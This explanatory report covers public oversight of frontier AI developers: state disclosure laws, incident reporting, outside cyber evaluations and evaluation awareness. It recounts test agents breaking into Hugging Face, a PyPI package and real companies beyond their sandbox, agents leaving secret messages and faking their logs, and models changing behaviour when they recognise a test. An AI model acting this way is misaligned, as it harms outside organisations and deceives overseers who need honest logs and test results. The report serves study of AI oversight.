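# Public oversight of powerful AI developers: how outsiders inspect, constrain and correct them

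## What oversight of AI developers consists of

Public oversight of AI developers means people outside an AI company finding out what the company and its models are doing, judging it, and getting faults corrected. Regulators, judges, independent testers, journalists, investors, customers and voters all do some of this work. Most of it concerns a few frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The cutoff is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) includes general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) mentions five frontier developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft.

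### Why outsiders know less

Any manufacturer knows more about its product than its customers do. The gap is unusually wide for frontier AI because much of what outsiders want to know about happens inside the company and leaves few public traces.

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model does well on a vast range of examples and exercises. If the model picks up bad habits during training, such as cheating on its exercises, the signs appear in the company's logs, which outsiders do not see, long before they appear in a product.

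Internal use is even harder for outsiders to observe. It means a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for research and operations. Charnock and colleagues note that developers increasingly give safety-critical tasks and parts of their own AI research to their most capable models. A model may therefore be writing code and running experiments inside a company well before the public can try it. Some models never go on sale, so outsiders have no product to test.

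Outsiders may also not learn about failed tests, since the developer decides which results to publish. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information is rarely detailed enough to show the exact conditions of a test, whether its result would hold elsewhere, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Some developers let outsiders see more, but usually under private contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and the developer can influence when the work happens, what it covers and what gets published.

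Part of this secrecy is justified. A full account of how a model broke into a computer system would help future intruders, and a company that published its security arrangements would weaken them. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety details should stay confidential, and add that interpreting them takes expertise. Publishing more would narrow the gap but could not close it, so somebody independent also has to examine material that the public cannot see.

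### The four steps

Oversight, in AI as in older industries, comes down to four steps:

1. Obtain evidence of what the company and its products do.
2. Judge that evidence against a standard.
3. Apply pressure, so that the company has a reason to fix whatever falls short.
4. Check that the company did fix it.

A case from aviation shows that the early steps of oversight achieve little without the later ones. In June 1972 the rear cargo door of a DC-10 airliner blew off over Windsor, Ontario. The crew landed safely, so American investigators had an almost intact aircraft to examine. They found that ground staff could close the door without fully engaging its latches, judged the design unsafe and recommended changes. The Federal Aviation Administration could have issued a binding order, but it settled for a voluntary repair programme by the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. One DC-10 then left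 the factory with paperwork that wrongly recorded the modifications as complete, and no one caught the error. In March 1974 that aircraft lost the same door outside Paris, and all 346 people aboard died. The evidence and judgement had been sound, but the pressure on the manufacturer was weak and the check on the repair failed. The later steps also depend on the earlier ones. If the first aircraft had been lost at sea, investigators might never have known which part to fix. Without a standard for what a safe latch must do, the manufacturer could have blamed the baggage handler who forced the handle shut.

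In AI, most of the specialist vocabulary belongs to the first step. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might give a model several hundred hacking tasks and count how many it solves. How much the tester can learn depends on access. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also examine the model's weights, which are internal numbers fixed by training, and its activations, which are internal numbers computed each time the model runs. Most outside evaluations of frontier models have gone through an API, a connection over which one program sends requests to another. Charnock and colleagues point out that these tests sometimes cover pre-release versions, or versions with the usual refusals removed, but still give evaluators little view of how the model interacts with the company's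 own systems. White-box access would not provide that view either, because it covers the model but not the staff, monitoring and passwords around it.

Much of the evidence reaches the public through system cards and audit reports. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests and safeguards. An audit report presents the results of an audit, which is an independent check of a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. For example, an evaluator may establish that a model can write malicious software, while an auditor checks whether the company blocks requests for such software as it promised, and whether anyone there would notice if the block stopped working.

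The second step requires criteria, which can come from laws, industry standards or the developer's own safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a given threshold. The framework's weakness is that the company wrote it and can rewrite it. It is still useful, because a company that breaks its own published promise has trouble arguing that the promise was unreasonable.

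Pressure on a developer can come from a fine, a lawsuit, a lost contract, a nervous investor or an election. To check whether the developer has corrected the problem, the overseer has to gather evidence again. An outsider whom the developer admitted for a single investigation may have no way to return and do this.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models they were testing had broken into the systems of outside organisations. The models were undergoing cybersecurity evaluations, in which an AI agent (a model that works through a long task on its own, using software tools) is supposed to break into only a practice target. Developers run these tests without some of the safeguards that protect released products, to measure the most a model can do.

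OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws. Some of them inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions, and they broke into its production systems to get them. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Roughly 700 agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

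Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it, or whether the model was a commercial one or one that anybody could download. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led staff to the agents' activity, and on 20 July they connected it with the attack. The software developer Simon Willison, who pieced together a timeline from a video about the events, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on 21 July.

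In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen an agent reach the internet against the rules, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not yet understand how far the problem went. No outsider could have known of either event. The model that did most of the damage was, according to OpenAI (2026), an internal research prototype that the company had never intended to release, so no customer would ever have used it.

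The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to hold ExploitGym and related test material. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. The agents also used four accounts on four other online services, two of them only to read what was there, and took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud provider. Modal's technology chief confirmed the takeover to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and said that Modal's own platform was not compromised. OpenAI's agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, though the company found no effect on its customers' data.

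OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Staff began on 23 July, went through 141,006 test runs and within a day found three incidents, each involving a different version of Anthropic's model, Claude. The company notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

In the most damaging case, the model Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company whose name matched a real company's web address. In four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company,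 and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The earliest of these intrusions happened in April, about three months before anyone noticed. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had detected anything.

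A fourth case followed on 9 September, according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic's July search missed the case because it left out a set of test records, and staff found the gap in August while preparing material for a review by METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

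The same Anthropic assessment revised the company's account of the first three incidents. It listed deleted records among the harm done by Opus 4.7, which the July account had not mentioned. It also withdrew much of the July explanation. In July the company had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had been told they had no internet access and mistook the real systems for part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models had acted recklessly. To its credit, Anthropic said it should not have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims in July about what Claude believed. But anyone who relied only on the 30 July account would have had an incomplete description of the harm and, by the company's own later assessment,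 a wrong explanation of the cause.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also found that in 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July, agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm, according to the passage of its report quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026).

No regulator or auditor discovered any of the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Hugging Face detected its attacker without help but could not identify it, even with more than 17,000 recorded events, because the other half of the evidence was at OpenAI. For the organisations that had noticed nothing, the developer's records were almost the only evidence. OpenAI might have come forward even if no victim had gone public first, since its own alert on 19 July arose separately. But Anthropic began its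 search only because OpenAI had disclosed, and the public would probably not have heard of Anthropic's cases, or not so soon, if any of these steps had not happened.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes one response, an investigation by three outside researchers on OpenAI's premises. The European Commission has requested information, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission may open formal proceedings in December or January. Other responses include action by the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, and a class action.

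## What developers must publish and report

OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to disclose the summer 2026 incidents. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so any specific duty to disclose them could only have come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish certain documents and report certain incidents. Only California's is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

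Disclosure laws put a company's claims on record, so that a regulator, a journalist or an employee can later compare them with what the company did. How well this works depends on who receives each document, whether the recipient can check it, and what the company loses if the document is false or missing. Under the three state laws, companies must publish safety frameworks and reports on newly released models. They must send incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use to state officials, and these documents are exempt from public-records requests.

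### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

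Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks from internal use. The law does not set the thresholds or prescribe the safeguards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this a "very light-touch approach" in its analysis of the bill. The company must review its framework every year. It may weaken its commitments, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

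A developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer need only give basics such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and contact details. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The duty applies only when the developer makes the model available to third parties for use, so a model that stays inside the company, like the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, needs no transparency report.

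A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The act itself gives no one the power to inspect that version, although the state could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

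SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The same cap applies to a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident and a breach of the company's own framework. For the smallest company the penalty covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause names only large developers, so the act sets no fine for smaller developers that fail in their duties. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is also unclear what counts as violating a framework. The act leaves open, for instance, whether a lapse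 lasting several months is one violation or many.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July. Both states use California's computing power and revenue thresholds. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the result a de facto national standard because developers will operate their models in all three states. A federal statute could still override the state laws.

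| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
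| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration with the state | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. To register, a large developer must name its main owners and contacts and pay a share of the cost of administering the law.

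Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance with the law's section on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the findings. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

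The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that the process works. That seems mostly right, but the auditor will measure the company largely against a framework that the company wrote, so a vague framework will be easy to satisfy. Incident reporting is in a different section of the act, and the audit covers it only to the extent that the framework deals with incidents. The act also entitles state officials only to the redacted report, so an auditor chosen and paid by the developer may see more than the regulator does.

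### Why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", and SB 53 recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. Public accounts of the Hugging Face attack describe stolen credentials and datasets, and no injuries.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. SB 53 reserves "catastrophic risk" for a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. OpenAI's agents did carry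 out a cyberattack that no human was directing. But no public account suggests that Hugging Face's losses came anywhere near $1 billion.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

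The deception clause is the only one that requires no injury or large loss, and it is the hardest to rule out. METR's investigation found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that this expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack practice targets. If the exclusion does not apply, the remaining question is whether the agents' deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the act does not explain further.

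California's officials decided that the attack was not reportable. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Snow spoke before METR published its findings in late August. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the similar incidents Anthropic and Meta disclosed did not trigger the law either.

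The public would have learned little from a mandatory report of the attack. OpenAI announced its responsibility a day after discovering it, while SB 53 would have allowed 15 days to file a report. That report would have been confidential, and the state does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until 1 January 2027.

A wider definition could have mattered more for earlier events. If it had required OpenAI to report the agent that its staff saw reaching the internet in late May, California might have known of the problem weeks before the attack. Voluntary disclosure also has gaps. Mission Local cites a later Reuters report that linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

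New York and Illinois copied California's four clauses, so their 72-hour deadline would not have applied to the attack either. New York could close the gap without a new statute, because its regulator may consider additional reporting requirements by rule (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026). California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and the review assigned to it under SB 53 covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

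In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stricter security requirements. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, objected that the costs could form a "moat" protecting established developers from newer rivals, though he acknowledged that the protections might be necessary anyway. OpenAI itself said its new safeguards had brought great cost and delay to its research. But SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from most of its duties, so Kimura's objection applies mainly if California extends the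 new rules to smaller companies.

### What employees can add

The company writes all of these documents except the Illinois audit report, so they may omit problems their authors do not know about or would rather not mention. An employee can reveal that a test never took place, that managers ignored a threshold, or that the company failed to file a required incident report.

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate, and may not use contracts to prevent such reports. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has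 broken the act.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update whoever made a report every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except those whom a report accuses. If an employee shows in court that they were punished partly for speaking up, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway.

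Such a channel might have brought the agent seen in late May to the attention of OpenAI's leaders sooner. It is less certain that the law would have protected an employee who reported it. The employee would have struggled to show, from what the agent had done by then, that it posed a danger of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A breach of the act would have been easier to show, since a company breaks the act when it fails to follow its own framework. But that argument works only if the framework's commitments are specific enough to show that the company broke one.

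The protection does not cover disclosures to the press. Employees in other roles must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois has adopted most of the same protections, but not California's rule on the burden of proof. New York's act has no equivalent protections.

### How much companies disclose

Two studies from December 2025 describe what companies were publishing just before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues, who work or worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave their reasoning and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

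Much of the shortfall came from vague or missing commitments. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

The scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since AI companies have had far less time than airlines or nuclear operators to develop these practices. Stelling and colleagues also measured what the documents promised, which they acknowledge may differ from what the companies do. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a company is careless, though it is better evidence that an Attorney General would find little in the framework to enforce.

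Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. SB 53 now requires companies to explain such changes, which should at least make them easier to spot, but the changes have continued. According to a July 2026 KQED report, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain red lines.

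*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers a broader range of public information about companies and their models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may be because the index added new indicators and companies in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. According to the index, this is because they have reason to avoid a low score but little reason to seek a high one.

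Neither study can show whether companies follow their frameworks now that California law requires them to. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Whether disclosure is enough

One argument for requiring only disclosure is that legislators do not yet know enough to write good technical rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for later regulation without halting the development of a valuable technology. Publication can also improve companies' behaviour without a regulator. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company publicly commits to a safeguard, its rivals find it harder to call that safeguard impractical. Publishing a framework also turns a voluntary promise into one the state can enforce,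 which adds little burden for a company that was already keeping it.

Critics reply that outsiders cannot tell whether the documents are true. Charnock and colleagues argue that material a company can share outside its offices is a poor basis for judging its live systems and internal practices, for example whether its monitors catch a misbehaving agent and whether staff then respond.

At the August hearing, for example, Kyla Guru of Anthropic told legislators that the company had found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems "believing that they were still inside this evaluation exercise", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). By September Anthropic had found a fourth case and withdrawn much of that explanation. The legislators had no independent way to check Guru's account.

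There is no sign that Guru was dishonest, and SB 53's ban on false statements does not apply to reasonable mistakes made in good faith. A disclosure law can deter lying, but an honest error may go uncorrected until someone with access to the records finds it. Anthropic did correct its own account, which is a point in favour of trusting disclosure, but it found the fourth case only while preparing for METR's review.

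OpenAI also let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, but on narrow terms. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the investigation, the only external one, was limited to six days and seven questions agreed in advance. METR's researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to give METR any access.

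## Testing models from the outside

Outside evaluators need not take a developer's documents on trust. They can set the model tasks of their own and record what it does.

### How an evaluation works

An evaluator first chooses a risk and works out what a model would have to do to cause the harm. For cyberattacks, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" under its safety framework if the model can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

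The evaluator then builds tasks that stand in for the risk. Poorly chosen tasks can invalidate the evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, gives the example of a bioweapons test that actually measures general knowledge of microbiology. If the tasks are so easy that every model solves them all, or so hard that none solves any, the scores are little help in judging how close a model is to being dangerous.

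The third step is elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance. A model that fails with one attempt and little computing power may succeed with ten attempts, better software tools and more time. The evaluator then scores the results, which is easy when the model clearly passes or fails, and harder when experts have to grade a written plan.

Finally, the evaluator or the developer compares the score with a threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model that crosses a capability threshold usually needs extra safeguards, and the developer must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The comparison almost always requires judgement, because no score on practice networks corresponds exactly to a phrase like "hardened targets". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also warns that a capability score does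 not measure risk. Risk depends on who can use the model, what stops them misusing it and how well their potential victims defend themselves.

### Capability, safeguards and disposition

Evaluators may test what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, or what it tends to do when left to choose. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) treats these as separate kinds of test and adds another that measures how much a model helps a human attacker. The results can be very different for a single model, as they are for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

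*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes capability tests by Irregular, a private company that specialises in cybersecurity evaluations. In attacks on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the "Easy" challenges, 30% of the "Medium" ones, 39% of the "Hard" ones and none of the "Elite" ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of the first three levels and none of the Elite challenges. Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the difficulty labels are probably rough.

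OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help in tests that used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. This is a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 59%, but an attacker can try again. If each new trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within eight attempts, unless the company noticed and closed the account first.

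To test how GPT-6 Astra tends to behave, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it into simulated software projects. In 29.2% of the simulations, it carried out a supply-chain attack by planting malicious code in software that other people would install. It also invented fake identities, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). The model touched no real systems.

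Each kind of test needs different conditions. To measure capability, evaluators remove the model's safeguards and push it as hard as possible, but they have to leave the safeguards on when testing how well those work. A disposition test should resemble ordinary use closely enough that the model behaves as it normally would, which is becoming difficult to arrange.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI began in 2023 and has studied more than 30 frontier systems. Some of its cybersecurity tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The range has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all of them in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per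 attempt.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results from the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, an earlier range, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted route for the attacker, so a model could succeed only by finding a weakness that the designers had not put there.

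Each model began with a connection to the network but no login details. Its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and gave them no internet access.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median run taking 15.4 hours and costing $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

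News coverage emphasized GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some reports compared that time with the five months people had spent on the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that those months were spent building the network, not breaking into it. AISI did not have human experts attempt the same attack in these tests.

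Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The range had automated defences but no security team to notice an intruder and respond, so the result does not show whether the models could have avoided detection. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well with the simulation software. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold. AISI plans to test models separately with and without this extra access in the next version.

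Other differences are harder to weigh. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to search. A more determined evaluator might also have got better results from all three models. AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" and says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions.

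Even with these caveats, taking over a network 12 times in a row is strong evidence of a model's ability. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of doing so, which makes a much lower rate unlikely under the same conditions. The test also allows a fair comparison between the three OpenAI models, though AISI has yet to test other companies' models on Zero Energy. Irregular found a similar jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on different tasks, so the improvement is unlikely to be specific to one range.

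The result also gave outsiders a check on OpenAI's own judgement: it had rated both Astra models Critical, and AISI's findings support that rating. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a developer's tests often exposes mistakes, such as a biased scoring method or a result that depends on small differences in wording. Outside testing is therefore good at showing that a dangerous ability exists, that a particular safeguard can fail, or that a company's published score is unreliable, but much worse at showing that a model is safe.

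### What a clean record proves

Suppose an evaluator runs a model through *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

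A model that completes 3,000 trials without a failure could still fail as often as once in every 1,000 uses, or a million times in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials cannot show that. To lower that upper bound to one failure in a billion uses, the evaluator would need about three billion clean trials.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the trials are independent and each is a random draw from the situations the model will meet in real use. Neither assumption is likely to hold. Evaluators often run the same few hundred tasks many times, and ten runs of one task provide much less information than one run of each of ten different tasks. For example, all four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company resulted from the same coincidence of names, so an evaluator could have run a different task 100,000 times without finding the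 problem.

Some users deliberately search for requests that make a model fail and share what they find, so a flaw that appears once in a million ordinary conversations may appear in every conversation of someone who knows how to trigger it. Copies of a model also have the same weaknesses, and agents that work together can spread a failure. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face left each other messages, so counting them as 700 independent trials would make little sense.

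Models can also behave differently in tests than in real use, in unexpected ways. The OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six handled them less well in the tests than in comparable real use. This is reassuring about those models, but it also means that their test scores were a poor guide to their behaviour in real use.

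### When a model recognises the test

A common explanation for such gaps is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass a disposition test and then misbehave in real use. It could also deliberately do badly on a capability test, making the result unreliable.

Anthropic has measured how often recognising a test affects what its models do. By its scoring, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no idea of how Mythos 5.2's behaviour changed as a result. This is a serious gap, because readers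 cannot tell whether the 43% figure should make them trust the model more or less.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous writer peralice (2026) reports a small experiment on whether models cheat less when told they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, given a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat, did so in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same statement made almost no difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and this comparison used only one task, so peralice calls the findings very tentative.

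Other research has found weaker effects. Hsu and Arnesen saw no significant change when they told an agent only that it was in an evaluation. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its performance substantially, while telling it a false purpose made its performance worse. These results may be consistent with peralice's, because the sentence peralice added also hinted at what the test was for. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did when they didn't say so. Counting such remarks is therefore a poor way to estimate how much a result is distorted.

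Even measuring whether a model recognizes a test is difficult. Researchers typically show a model transcripts from tests and from real use and ask it to tell them apart. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that the ranking of models could change depending on which model had produced the real-use transcripts. Questions that drew out one model's awareness well sometimes did little better than chance with another.

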